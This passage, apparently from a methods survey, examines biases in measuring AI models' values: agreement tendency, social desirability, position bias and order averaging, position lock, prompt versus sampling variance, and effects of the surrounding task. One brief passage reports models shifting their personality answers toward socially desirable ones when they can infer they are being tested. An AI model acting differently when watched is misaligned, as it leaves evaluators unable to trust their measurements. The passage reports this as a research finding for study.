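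Another model might answer 4 and 2, which gives the same content score of 4 and no agreement tendency. A third might answer 5 to both statements, which gives a neutral content score of 3 and an agreement tendency of +2. A survey with only the first statement would wrongly rank the third model above the second on tradition.

The method is less accurate at the ends of the scale. A model with a true content score of 5 and an agreement tendency of +1 would answer 6 and 2 if the scale allowed it. Instead it answers 5 and 2, and the formulas give 4.5 and +0.5, which underestimates both. The two statements also have to be real opposites. Someone may disagree that tradition is important without thinking that it is unimportant.

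The allow-or-forbid questions work like reversed items, so they give a rough idea of how large the tendency to say yes can be. A respondent who says yes to allowing something should say no to forbidding it, so yes answers should average 50% across the two versions. The result of −60.4 for the smallest base version of Llama 2 implies an average of about 80%. The average is about 71% for the largest base version and 48% for its chat version. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned toward no, with an average of 37% yes answers.

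But "yes" was always option A in these questions, and we already know that small base models favour that letter. Their 80% could come from a tendency to agree, a preference for the letter A, a preference for the first option, or all three. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to swap the places and letters of "yes" and "no" as well as reversing the question. Several of the 40 pairs were also imperfect opposites. One pair asked whether technology companies should restrict false information online and whether they should be forbidden from doing so, and a person could reasonably answer no to both.

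### Socially desirable answers

People also tend to give answers that make them look good, which is called social desirability bias. Psychologists measure it with statements that few people could honestly endorse. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" from one such scale and asks models whether such statements are true of them.

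A model's answer of "true" is hard to interpret here. A person who claims always to admit mistakes is probably exaggerating, because people find that hard to do. But a developer might have trained a model to admit mistakes whenever a user points them out. The model's answer could be roughly accurate, and the scale would still count it as a sign of bias.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item Big Five personality questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models' scores moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait when they could infer that someone was evaluating them. A model's personality should not depend on whether it can recognise a test, so the change in scores is evidence of bias whatever the model's real traits are.

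*The Personality Trap* (2026) concludes from this work that questionnaires may partly measure this tendency instead of stable traits. It considers the problem especially relevant to questionnaires with a built-in measure of social desirability, such as the short Eysenck personality questionnaire.

One reason to send the items of a value questionnaire separately is that a model can recognise the test more easily when it sees them all in one prompt.

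Social desirability is harder to remove from a value profile than the other biases. If a model's tendency to agree adds one point to every rating, centring the ratings on their mean removes it. Social desirability might instead add a point to benevolence and subtract half a point from power, and centring preserves that difference. Reversing the order of two options doesn't remove the bias either, because benevolence looks better than power in either order.

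*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* found that pairing equally desirable statements reduces models' tendency to choose answers that sound good. But there may be no equally attractive ways to describe caring for others and controlling them. Matching the statements could also remove a real difference, because a developer who trains a model to be benevolent is deliberately making it favour the more desirable option.

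## Does showing the options in both orders remove position bias?

Researchers usually deal with position bias by asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the answers, so that no option gains overall from coming first. But averaging makes the model's preferences look weaker than they are, and if the bias is strong enough, a model with a clear preference gets the same score as a model with none.

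### How averaging weakens a preference

Suppose a model chooses between security and hedonism. Let $d$ be its log-odds of choosing security if order had no effect, and let $b$ be the amount that coming first adds to an option's log-odds. The log-odds of choosing security are $d+b$ when security comes first and $d-b$ when it comes second. The average of the two is $d$, so averaging the log-odds removes the bias completely.

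Most surveys average the probabilities instead, which is what happens when a researcher counts how often the model chose security across all the draws:

$$\bar{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\big], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. If $d$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, which are invented numbers, the model chooses security with probability .953 when it comes first and .269 when it comes second. The mean is .611, which has log-odds of 0.45, so it understates the preference by more than half. The table keeps $d$ at 1 and changes only the bias.

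| Bias $b$ | Security first | Security second | Mean | Log-odds of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .731 | .731 | .731 | 1.00 |
| 1 | .881 | .500 | .690 | 0.80 |
| 2 | .953 | .269 | .611 | 0.45 |
| 4 | .993 | .047 | .520 | 0.08 |
| 6 | .999 | .007 | .503 | 0.01 |

As $b$ grows, the first probability approaches 1 and the second approaches 0, so the mean approaches .5 whatever $d$ is. A researcher who can see the probabilities could average the log-odds instead, which would still give exactly 1 in the bottom row. But with only 20 sampled answers in each order, this model would most likely choose the first option all 40 times, and the researcher could not detect its preference.

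*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this loss for language models that judge pairs of replies. When two options are nearly equal, averaging the probabilities multiplies the log-odds by about $1-D^2$, where $D = \tanh(b/2)$. $D$ is the difference between how often the judge picks the first and the second of two equally good options. If a judge picks the first one 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.8, and averaging leaves 36% of the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality.

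Liu and colleagues also tested the formula on 15 real judges. They estimated each judge's bias on one set of prompts and used it to predict the loss of sensitivity on another. The predicted and observed losses had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Averaging both orders left the median judge with 93% of its sensitivity, but left Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, with only 54%. The loss is small for most judges but severe for a few, which is a problem for anyone comparing how firmly different models hold their values.

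Averaging also shrinks small preferences proportionally more than large ones. Suppose benevolence is 1 above security, and security is 1 above power, so benevolence is 2 above power. If the position bias $b$ is 2, the averaged answers give gaps of 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05, and the first two no longer add up to the third. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that order-averaged probabilities generally can't follow the Bradley-Terry model when there is any position bias. A poor fit may therefore come from the averaging even if the language model's preferences are coherent.

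### Position lock that looks like neutrality

A preprint from July 2026 shows what this can do to a value survey. The researchers wrote 18 workplace dilemmas that each set two values against each other, such as loyalty and fairness or stimulation and security. Nine models had to answer each dilemma with a single letter, 40 times in all, 20 in each order. If $P$ is the share of draws in which a model chose the first value, its extremity on that dilemma is

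$$E = |2P - 1|$$

The score is 0 for an even split and 1 if the model chooses the same value every time. The researchers averaged this score over the 18 dilemmas. They also counted a dilemma as position-locked if the model's more frequent answer was the same letter in both orders.

| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
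| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 |

Position bias can make a model's values seem mild or balanced, as they do for the three models with the lowest extremity scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered "B" in 95% of its draws, whichever value B stood for. Opus 4.8 had an extremity of 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven. Sonnet 5 had an extremity of 0.09 on its locked dilemmas and 0.87 on the rest, so its overall score of 0.48 describes hardly any of its answers.

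The two columns have a correlation of −0.986. This looks like a striking discovery, but most of it follows from the definitions, as the researchers themselves point out. Let $a_1$ be the share of "A" answers when the first value is option A, and $a_2$ the share when it is option B. Then $P = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 + 1 - a_2)$, and so

$$E = |a_1 - a_2|$$

A dilemma counts as locked when $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both above one half or both below it. They can then differ by at most 0.5, and if the model gives the same letter every time, they don't differ at all. A model that does this on half its dilemmas can't have an average extremity above 0.5, whatever its values are. The correlation reflects how the index works, and it would be high for almost any set of models that differ in how often they lock.

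### How much lock to expect by chance

Some dilemmas will look locked even if the model has no position bias. Suppose an indifferent model picks A or B at random. In 20 draws, the chance of a 10–10 tie is .176, which leaves .412 for a majority of A and .412 for a majority of B. The chance of getting the same majority letter in both orders is

$$2 \times .412^2 = .339$$

If a model answered at random, we would expect about 6 of the 18 dilemmas to look locked, with a standard deviation of 2. DeepSeek's 18 is far above this and Opus's 11 is clearly above it, but Sonnet's 9 could be chance. Random answers would produce GPT-5.5's zero in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

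Collecting more draws makes this problem slightly worse because ties become rarer. The chance rate rises to .42 with 100 draws per order and approaches .5 as draws increase. Counting how often the model answers "A" works better. A model that answers at random does so in about 20 of its 40 draws, while a fully locked model does so in all 40 or none. The researchers suggest an exact test on this split for each dilemma but have not yet run it.

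### The same model through different clients

The low scores also depended on how the researchers accessed the models. They first used Opus 4.8 through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own system prompt (standing instructions). They then sent the same questions directly to Anthropic's programming interface, first without reasoning and then with reasoning allowed at the highest effort setting.

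| Access to Opus 4.8 | Extremity | Locked dilemmas (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.34 | 11 |
| Direct | 0.66 | 7 |
| Direct, reasoning allowed | 0.64 | 4 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash changed even more. The researchers first queried it through a client that left it too little room to reason before answering. When they switched to DeepSeek's own interface and allowed reasoning, extremity rose from 0.06 to 0.63 and the answers followed the content of the options.

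The researchers attribute much of this to reasoning. That is plausible for DeepSeek, but the evidence for Opus is weaker. Its extremity rose before reasoning was allowed and then stayed about the same. Even at the highest setting, it reasoned in only 127 of 720 draws, and its counts of 7 and 4 locked dilemmas are both compatible with the chance rate. In a later test with Opus 5, raising the effort setting increased the share of answers with reasoning from 0 to 21.8% without changing extremity. But at most one of that model's dilemmas was locked at any setting, so reasoning had almost no locks to remove.

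The system prompt did affect the answers. When queried directly, without a system prompt, Opus refused to choose in about a tenth of the draws, on the grounds that a single letter would distort the decision. Adding a generic prompt for an AI agent eliminated the refusals and changed its choice probabilities by 0.17 on average. But this did not reproduce the answers from Claude Code, so we still don't know what in that program caused the lock.

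### Could a lock be a sign of indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret locked answers as indifference. They think models have learned to stick to one letter when they have to choose but have no preference. On pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o favoured A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B, each fairly consistently.

An ordinary position bias would produce the same pattern and also explain why their utilities fitted better after averaging. At a temperature of 0, a model biased towards the first option picks it in both orders whenever the bias $b$ is larger than the preference $d$, whichever option the model prefers. GPT-4o's locked answer to the choice between a car and $3,000 therefore shows only that its preference was weaker than its bias, not that it was zero. DeepSeek's answers are harder to explain as indifference, since it was locked on all 18 dilemmas and then made clear choices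 on the same dilemmas. But reasoning might have created those preferences instead of revealing them, and the preprint's researchers don't treat the later answers as the model's true values.

One way to investigate is to offer the model a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models "equal preference" and "depends" alongside the two values, and they chose one of these in 48.2% to 100% of direct questions about their preferences. Forced choice therefore hides many neutral answers, but these answers aren't a clean measure of indifference, because a model that answers "depends" may have strong preferences that vary with the situation. Making one option gradually better, as with the money and the car, gives more information because it shows how large an advantage is needed to overcome the lock.

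### Opposite choices survive

Averaging the two orders makes a preference look weaker but doesn't reverse it. If the bias adds the same amount to whichever option comes first, the average is above .5 when $d$ is positive and below .5 when $d$ is negative. So if two models' averages are clearly on opposite sides of .5, the models have opposite content preferences. A fully locked model can't produce this result, because its average stays near .5.

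In the preprint, two models counted as disagreeing only if they chose opposite values and both were more than 0.1 from an even split. By this rule, GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 disagreed on 10 of the 18 dilemmas, and Haiku and Grok-3 on eight. DeepSeek, in its locked state, disagreed with no other model, but this doesn't show whether it shared their values. With 40 draws, the margin of sampling error around an even split is about 0.16. Using this as the threshold reduced the disagreements across all 36 pairs of models from 136 to 113, so most of them did not involve near-even splits.

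Differences in the strength of a preference are much less reliable. If two models both choose fairness over loyalty, one in 95% of draws and the other in 65%, the second may care less about fairness or just have a stronger position bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found a similar pattern when twelve models chose between investments. The models' rankings were fairly stable, but moving an option to another position could change how strongly they preferred it.

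The preprint is a small study that has not been peer reviewed. Its dilemmas do not come from a validated questionnaire, and four of the nine models are from Anthropic. The researchers also used a different program to reach each company's models, which may explain some of the differences between companies. Most of the prompts were in Korean. When the researchers translated them into English for eight of the models, choice probabilities changed by about 0.20 on average, and each model switched sides on two to six dilemmas. The problem exists regardless of these details because it follows from the arithmetic, but how common it is remains an open question.

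### A five-step check for position lock

The researchers propose a procedure that any forced-choice survey could add at little cost:

1. Ask every item in both orders.
2. For each item, record whether the model's majority letter is the same in both.
3. Report the share of locked items next to every measure of how decided the model is.
4. Don't interpret a low score until the share of locked items, with its margin of error, has been compared with the chance rate.
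5. If many items are locked, also report the score for the remaining items separately.

The score from the last step covers only the items on which the model responded to content. It tends to be higher than the overall score because locked items have low extremity by definition, so it can't represent the whole survey.

The check also depends on the parser. On a dilemma about pleasure and discipline, 26 of Haiku's 40 replies were refusals or hedges. The researchers' first parser accepted any A or B it found in the text, so Haiku appeared to have a position lock even though it had mostly refused or hedged.

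A model that always picks the first option, labeled A, may favor either the position or the letter. To tell which, the researcher also has to vary the letters independently of the order. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a test of how models play a simple game, does this with three pairs of letters, which takes 12 versions of each question.

### Comparing the corrections

The table shows what several alternatives to averaging probabilities give for the model with $d=1$ and $b=2$, assuming enough data to ignore random error.

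| Correction | Estimate of $d$ | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.45 | Weakens preferences |
| Average the log-odds | 1.00 | Needs token probabilities or many samples |
| Keep only pairs that agree in both orders | 2.00 | Discards 71% of the pairs |
| Fit a position term | 1.00 | Usually assumes the same bias for every pair |

Keeping only the pairs in which the model chooses the same option in both orders exaggerates its preference. With one answer in each order, the model chooses security twice with a probability of .953 × .269 = .256 and hedonism twice with a probability of .047 × .731 = .035. It therefore chooses security in 88% of the remaining pairs, although an unbiased model with the same preference would choose it 73% of the time. In general, the odds among the remaining pairs are $e^{2d}$ instead of $e^{d}$. A researcher could correct this by halving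 the log-odds, but would still lose most of the data.

The discarded pairs are also a biased selection. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models compare school texts that teachers had already rated. When the order changed, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict in 96% of the pairs with the largest differences in reading difficulty, but in only 66% of the closest pairs. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 46% and 9%. In a value survey, dropping reversals would remove most of the comparisons between values of similar importance, and those comparisons decide how such values are ordered in the profile. When Brocai and Becker kept reversals as ties, Gemma's reversals affected its ranking of the texts surprisingly little. That ranking had a correlation of .68 with the teachers' ranking, almost the same as the .69 for GPT-5.4 nano, which reversed far less often.

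*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured the effect of dropping items where a model picks the same position in both orders. It used data from an earlier study in which models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. In the median run, these items made up 40% of the total, and dropping them changed the share of choices for model-written text by 14.5 percentage points on average. Some of these items may not reflect position bias, since a model answering at random would pick the same position twice half the time. Żatuchin recommends recording the position of every answer and modelling its effect instead of removing the items.

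Fitting a position term in the Bradley-Terry model follows this advice, keeps every answer and requires no extra questions. Liu and colleagues found that this reduced the prediction error (log loss) on new questions by 14–23% across four datasets of judgements. In one dataset, it changed the top-ranked model from claude-v1 to GPT-4, in agreement with human votes.

The survey design has to separate a preference for a position from a preference for a value. If a survey always lists benevolence and universalism first and compares them only with power and achievement, a preference for the first option looks the same as a preference for the first two values. Cai and colleagues show that, as long as comparisons connect all the values, asking one pair in both orders is enough in principle to separate the two effects. Their method can still fail when a model is too consistent. If the model always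 picks the first option, the estimate of $b$ grows without limit and the answers contain no information about the utilities.

Longer lists take more runs to correct. Two options have two possible orders, four have 24, and ten have more than 3.6 million. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) used all 24 orders of four options for each question. It takes fewer runs to rotate the list, moving the last option to the front each time until every option has been in every place once. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, did this with classification tasks that had 20 options, running the model 20 times per question and averaging the log-probabilities. Before the correction, reversing the list changed about 33% of the answers. Afterwards, it changed 14% on one task and 18% on another. Rotation leaves most options next to the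 same neighbours, which may explain the remaining changes.

Fewer orders may be enough for a rating scale. The method in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) needs $2n$ orders to balance an $n$-point scale exactly, but the judges that benefited got about 85% of the ten-order improvement from the first five orders.

The design that needs the fewest queries shows each question in only one order and balances the answers' positions across the survey. *CCD-Bench* (2025) did this with 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten answers that represent different cultural regions. No region gained much overall, but models still favoured the first position. When models chose the Confucian Asia answer, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected without bias. The result for a single dilemma therefore still depends on the order in which its answers appeared. *Every Wrong Answer Counts*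 (2026) instead estimates each model's preference for each position, which would require nine position terms per model for a list of ten.

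## How much does a profile vary between samples, prompts and tasks?

Balancing the order of the options removes one source of error from a value profile, but the profile can still change when a researcher draws another sample, rewords the prompt, or asks the same questions in the middle of a different task. Sampling variation is the easiest to reduce, because it shrinks as the researcher makes more calls to the model. Rewording the prompt often affects the profile more, and a new task can change the answers in ways that may not be errors.

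### What repeated samples estimate

Sending the same prompt to a model 40 times shows how the model spreads its answers under that exact prompt. If the model picks security over hedonism with probability $p$, the share of security answers in $N$ draws has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If a model chooses an answer with probability .50 and is sampled 40 times, the standard error of the observed share is about .08, so the share will usually fall between .34 and .66. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

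The same formula applies to a poll of 40 people. Those people differ in age, upbringing and opinions, so a pollster can use their answers to learn about a population. But 40 draws from one model under one prompt are not equivalent to 40 respondents, because they differ only in the random choice of tokens. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), researchers who simulate survey participants still tend to carry over the assumptions of human surveys. The paper cites work by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu in which GPT-3.5 gave the same or nearly the same answer every time to several nuanced questions from social science.

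A choice rate also doesn't measure how strongly a model holds a value. The rate depends on the temperature. A model that answers with a single letter and chooses security over hedonism 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so 84% of the time at 0.5. If a model reasons before answering, a rate of 70% could arise because 70% of its samples follow a line of reasoning that always ends in security and the rest follow one that always ends in hedonism.

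Single answers are much noisier than averages. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), three questionnaire items came up twice with identical prompts, and 50 models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of the valid pairs. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same response scale. The models' average answers to those 35 items had a correlation of .915 between the two appearances. Some of this high correlation may come from a stable tendency to agree, which remains when answers to unrelated items are averaged.

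In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this noise on the PVQ-40. They gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters every item ten times in an identical prompt, and counted the items on which the answer changed at least once. They did the same with 1,613 scenarios that offer two actions. In one, a boy neglects his homework for computer games, and his parents can either talk with him or ban the games until he has finished his homework.

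| Model | PVQ-40 items with a changed answer | Scenarios with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |

Counting any change in a model's answer as inconsistency is a harsh test. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time has a 65% chance of giving a different one at least once in ten runs. On a six-point scale, the change could be as small as "like me" to "somewhat like me".

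The number of options also matters. When Du and colleagues added four options to the scenarios, GLM4-9B's rate for actions rose from 0% to 57.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 27.0% to 18.7%. Some of the new options, such as being more likely to choose A than B, nearly repeated the old ones, so part of GLM4-9B's increase may come from switching between answers that mean almost the same thing.

The models' confidence ratings did not reliably predict how stable their answers were. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 1, and the correlations between these ratings and stability ranged from −0.36 to 0.30.

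Repeating the same prompt can miss variation in a model's answers, and Mistral-7B is the clearest example. It never changed a PVQ-40 answer across ten identical prompts. But it kept its original answer only 20.5% of the time when the researchers paraphrased the questions, added spelling errors or altered the answer options. Three students gave the same answers to the original and paraphrased questions 95% of the time, although they did not see the other changes. When Mistral had to give its view in about five sentences instead of picking a number, it took the same stance in all ten replies on only 10% of the items.

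### Why extra prompts help more than extra samples

A researcher who ran only identical prompts would have concluded that Mistral's answers had no error. To include the effect of the prompt, let $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ be the standard deviation between equally good prompts and $\sigma_{\text{sample}}$ the standard deviation between draws from one prompt. If the researcher uses $P$ prompts and draws $N$ answers from each, the variance of the overall mean is

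$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{P\,N}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.5 points on a rating scale and the researcher can make 100 calls.

| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.07 |

Every row uses the same total number of calls, so the sampling term doesn't change. The error falls only because the prompt variance is divided by a larger number of prompts. With a single prompt, even a million draws would leave the error at 0.50.

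Using 100 prompts once each gives the smallest error, but it is hard to write 100 prompts that all mean the same thing. With only one draw from each, the researcher also can't tell how much of the spread comes from the prompts and how much from sampling. Ten prompts with ten draws each is a reasonable compromise.

Ignoring the prompt term is especially risky when comparing two models. Suppose model A averages 4.5 on benevolence and model B averages 4.2, each from 1,000 draws of one shared prompt. If we count only sampling error, the difference of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.02, so it looks certain. But if each model also reacts to the wording in its own way, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.7, and another prompt could easily put model B ahead. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) shows that equivalent wordings systematically shift the answers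 in surveys of simulated people, and proposes a significance test meant to hold across wordings.

Averaging over prompts can't remove every source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a longer version of the formula that also includes variation between items. The paper points out that variation from items, wordings and repeated draws shrinks as a researcher collects more of each, but the effects of the temperature, model version and scoring method do not. If all ten prompts use a temperature of 0, for instance, their average doesn't show how the model would answer at a temperature of 1. The researcher has to repeat the survey with other settings or report how much the result depends on them.

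### How much variation comes from irrelevant wording?

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager and colleagues judged the size of prompt effects by comparing them with the effect of telling the model to be a different person. They tested 13 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and reasoning switched off. The models answered two personality questionnaires rather than a value questionnaire.

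Each prompt had five components, and each component had five versions:

- **Persona:** five different people, such as a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga and puts off her financial paperwork.
- **Persona wording:** five descriptions of the same person.
- **Instruction:** five ways of asking for a rating, most of them adapted from earlier studies.
- **Item wording:** for example, "Is talkative" or "Often talks a great deal".
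- **Option symbols:** 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5.

All the combinations make 3,125 prompts for each questionnaire item. Only the persona should affect the answer, so the researchers treated the effects of the other four components as artifacts.

They compared prompts by the 1-Wasserstein distance between the models' answer distributions. This is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves along the scale. If $F(k)$ and $G(k)$ are the probabilities of a rating of $k$ or lower under two prompts, the distance on a five-point scale is

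$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |F(k) - G(k)|$$

Suppose a model gives ratings 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of .2, .6 and .2 under one prompt, and .4, .5 and .1 under another. The distance is the sum of the differences between the cumulative probabilities, |.2 − .4| + |.8 − .9| = 0.3. If the model always answered 4 under one prompt and always answered 5 under the other, the distance would be 1. If it always answered 1 and always answered 5, the distance would be 4. A measure that ignores the order of the ratings would give the same distance in both cases.

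On the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality questionnaire, answers to prompts that were supposed to mean the same thing differed by an average that ranged from 0.50 points for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral model to 1.05 points for the smallest Qwen model. The standard deviation of 0.5 in the worked example is realistic for a single item in models of this size. A value score averages several items, though, so some of the shifts may cancel out.

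Changing the instruction or the option symbols usually moved the answers further than rewording the persona or the item. Following the format more strictly did not prevent these shifts. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model put 99.9% of its probability on the listed options, yet its average distance was 0.63.

The researchers then calculated how much of the total variation each component explained. If $R_k^2$ is the share that component $k$ explains, the artifact share is

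$$\frac{\sum_{k \in \text{irrelevant}} R_k^2}{\sum_{k \in \text{irrelevant}} R_k^2 + R_{\text{persona}}^2}$$

If the four irrelevant components together explained 40% of the variation and the persona explained 20%, the artifact share would be 67%. The measured artifact share was above 50% for most models and most items. The persona mattered more in larger models, but some items still had an artifact share above 50% at 14 billion parameters. On the second questionnaire, which covers manipulative and antisocial traits, the median item had an artifact share of 80% to 100% in most models.

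These shares depend on the choice of personas, as Schwager and colleagues acknowledge. A taste for yoga and photography is little evidence of whether someone is talkative, and even less of whether she manipulates people. Five personas with sharply different characters would have produced more relevant variation and a lower artifact share. The distances of 0.5 to 1.05 are more useful for a value survey, because they measure how far the answers moved rather than how they compared with a particular set of personas. The researchers did not test any large commercial models.

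### Format changes in larger models

Larger models have a similar problem. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They used a temperature of 0 and averaged three runs, so sampling can explain very little of what they found. They varied the direction of the scale ("very important" to "not at all important", or the reverse) and whether the model had to reply with a number or the option's text.

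On a scale from 0 to 1, the differences between the average answers of people in 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the scale could therefore change whether a study finds a model closer to Germany than to Japan.

The shifts look somewhat larger than they are when compared with differences between country averages, because people within a country differ far more than those averages do. On a scale from 1 to 6, 0.114 is a little over half a point. Country averages are still the right comparison for any study that matches models to countries.

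Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in hiring decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in pairs that differed on one cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated 100 pairs for each of six dimensions. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales produced significant shifts on five of the six dimensions. Three other changes each produced significant shifts on three dimensions: asking the model to explain itself first, having it compare two letters instead of rating each separately, and giving it the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

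*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. In a later test using a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When the scale had a fifth, neutral option in the middle, it chose "No preference" in every comparison among 11 countries.

Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the way the question is asked creates the preference. The result is strong evidence against reading the forced choices as a plain statement of GPT-4o's values. But developers would want a model to answer "no preference" about human lives, so that answer may not be truer than the forced choices. Neither format can show what the model would do if it had to allocate something scarce.

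### Why some studies find consistent answers

Some earlier results were more favourable. For *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to help write roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in four languages. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases of one question, related questions on one topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Their inconsistency score is 0 when the answer distributions are identical and at most about 0.46 for questions with two possible answers. They also gave the American topics to 165 people.

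Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the people or more so. Across related questions on a topic, the people's inconsistency averaged 0.29, where 0 is completely consistent, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model's averaged 0.19. That model scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. The models were generally less consistent on controversial topics.

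Part of the models' advantage over people comes from how Moore and colleagues recorded the answers. They had token probabilities for the models but only a yes or a no from each person. If a model's probability of yes falls from .60 to .40 between two paraphrases, the two distributions are still similar, so the inconsistency score is close to zero. A person whose leaning shifted by the same small amount might answer yes and then no, which counts as a complete reversal.

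The score also favours models without clear opinions. Base models scored as more consistent than most of the assistant models built on them, and their consistency hardly varied between topics. A base model that splits its answers evenly on every question, as many did in the census study, would get a perfect score.

A different measure gives the opposite result for base models. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave the PVQ-40 to 21 models after short conversations about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, with another copy of the model playing the user. They ranked each model's ten values after each conversation and correlated the rankings. On this measure, a model whose answers don't depend on the question scores about zero, because its ranking is random. Every assistant model they tested was more stable than its base version. For the 70-billion-parameter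 Llama 2, the correlation was .17 for the base model and .47 for the chat model.

Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the most stable model, with a correlation of .84. Excluding its variants, Qwen-72B came next at .73. A correlation of .47 is poor, because a chat about chess gives a model no reason to value tradition more or less. Even with a correlation of .84, several values that are close in rank can swap positions.

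Kovač and colleagues also told the models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real-world personas. They measured whether the characters kept the same order on each value across conversations, for example whether Gandalf always scored higher than another character on benevolence. The highest correlations were only .43 for the Tolkien characters and .50 for the real-world personas, and stability fell further as the conversations got longer. This is mainly a problem for simulating people, since the correlations without a persona are the relevant ones for a model's own profile.

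All of these models are now old, and the figures will not apply to current ones. The studies disagree less than they seem to. Moore and colleagues mostly reworded questions, and rewording also had one of the smaller effects in *The Unsampled Truth*. The larger shifts came from changes to the instruction, the option symbols and the answer format, and from earlier conversation. Survey results that stay stable when questions are reworded may still shift under these other changes.

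### Changing the task around the question

Most of these tests ask the model directly about itself or its opinions. In actual use, models mostly make value judgements while doing other work, such as writing an article. Trhlik and colleagues varied the task while keeping the choice the same. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

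The five contexts were a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a neutral version with only the question. One line before the question named the task, and another after the options told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual, such as which has the higher life expectancy. Choices differed significantly between contexts in 37% of the 300 comparisons (five models, six questions and ten pairs of contexts), while chance alone would produce about 5%. The rate was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for the factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with significant shifts in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama-3.1-8B the least, with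 15.

As a control, the researchers also changed the wording and the temperature for Llama-3.3-70B while keeping the task the same.

| What changed | Significant shifts in Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |

The temperature result is what chance would produce, and the wording result is not far above chance. These percentages give the share of shifts that were detectable, not their size, and they come from one model. Still, they make it unlikely that the task effect is ordinary prompt noise.

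The shifts also went in the same direction, with every model ranking Global South countries higher in the video script and Global North countries higher in the neutral version, relative to its own average. The gap between the two groups moved by an average of 1.9 places on matters of taste and 0.4 places on the factual questions. The neutral prompt, which most value surveys use, was therefore near one end of the range and can't be treated as an average of the others.

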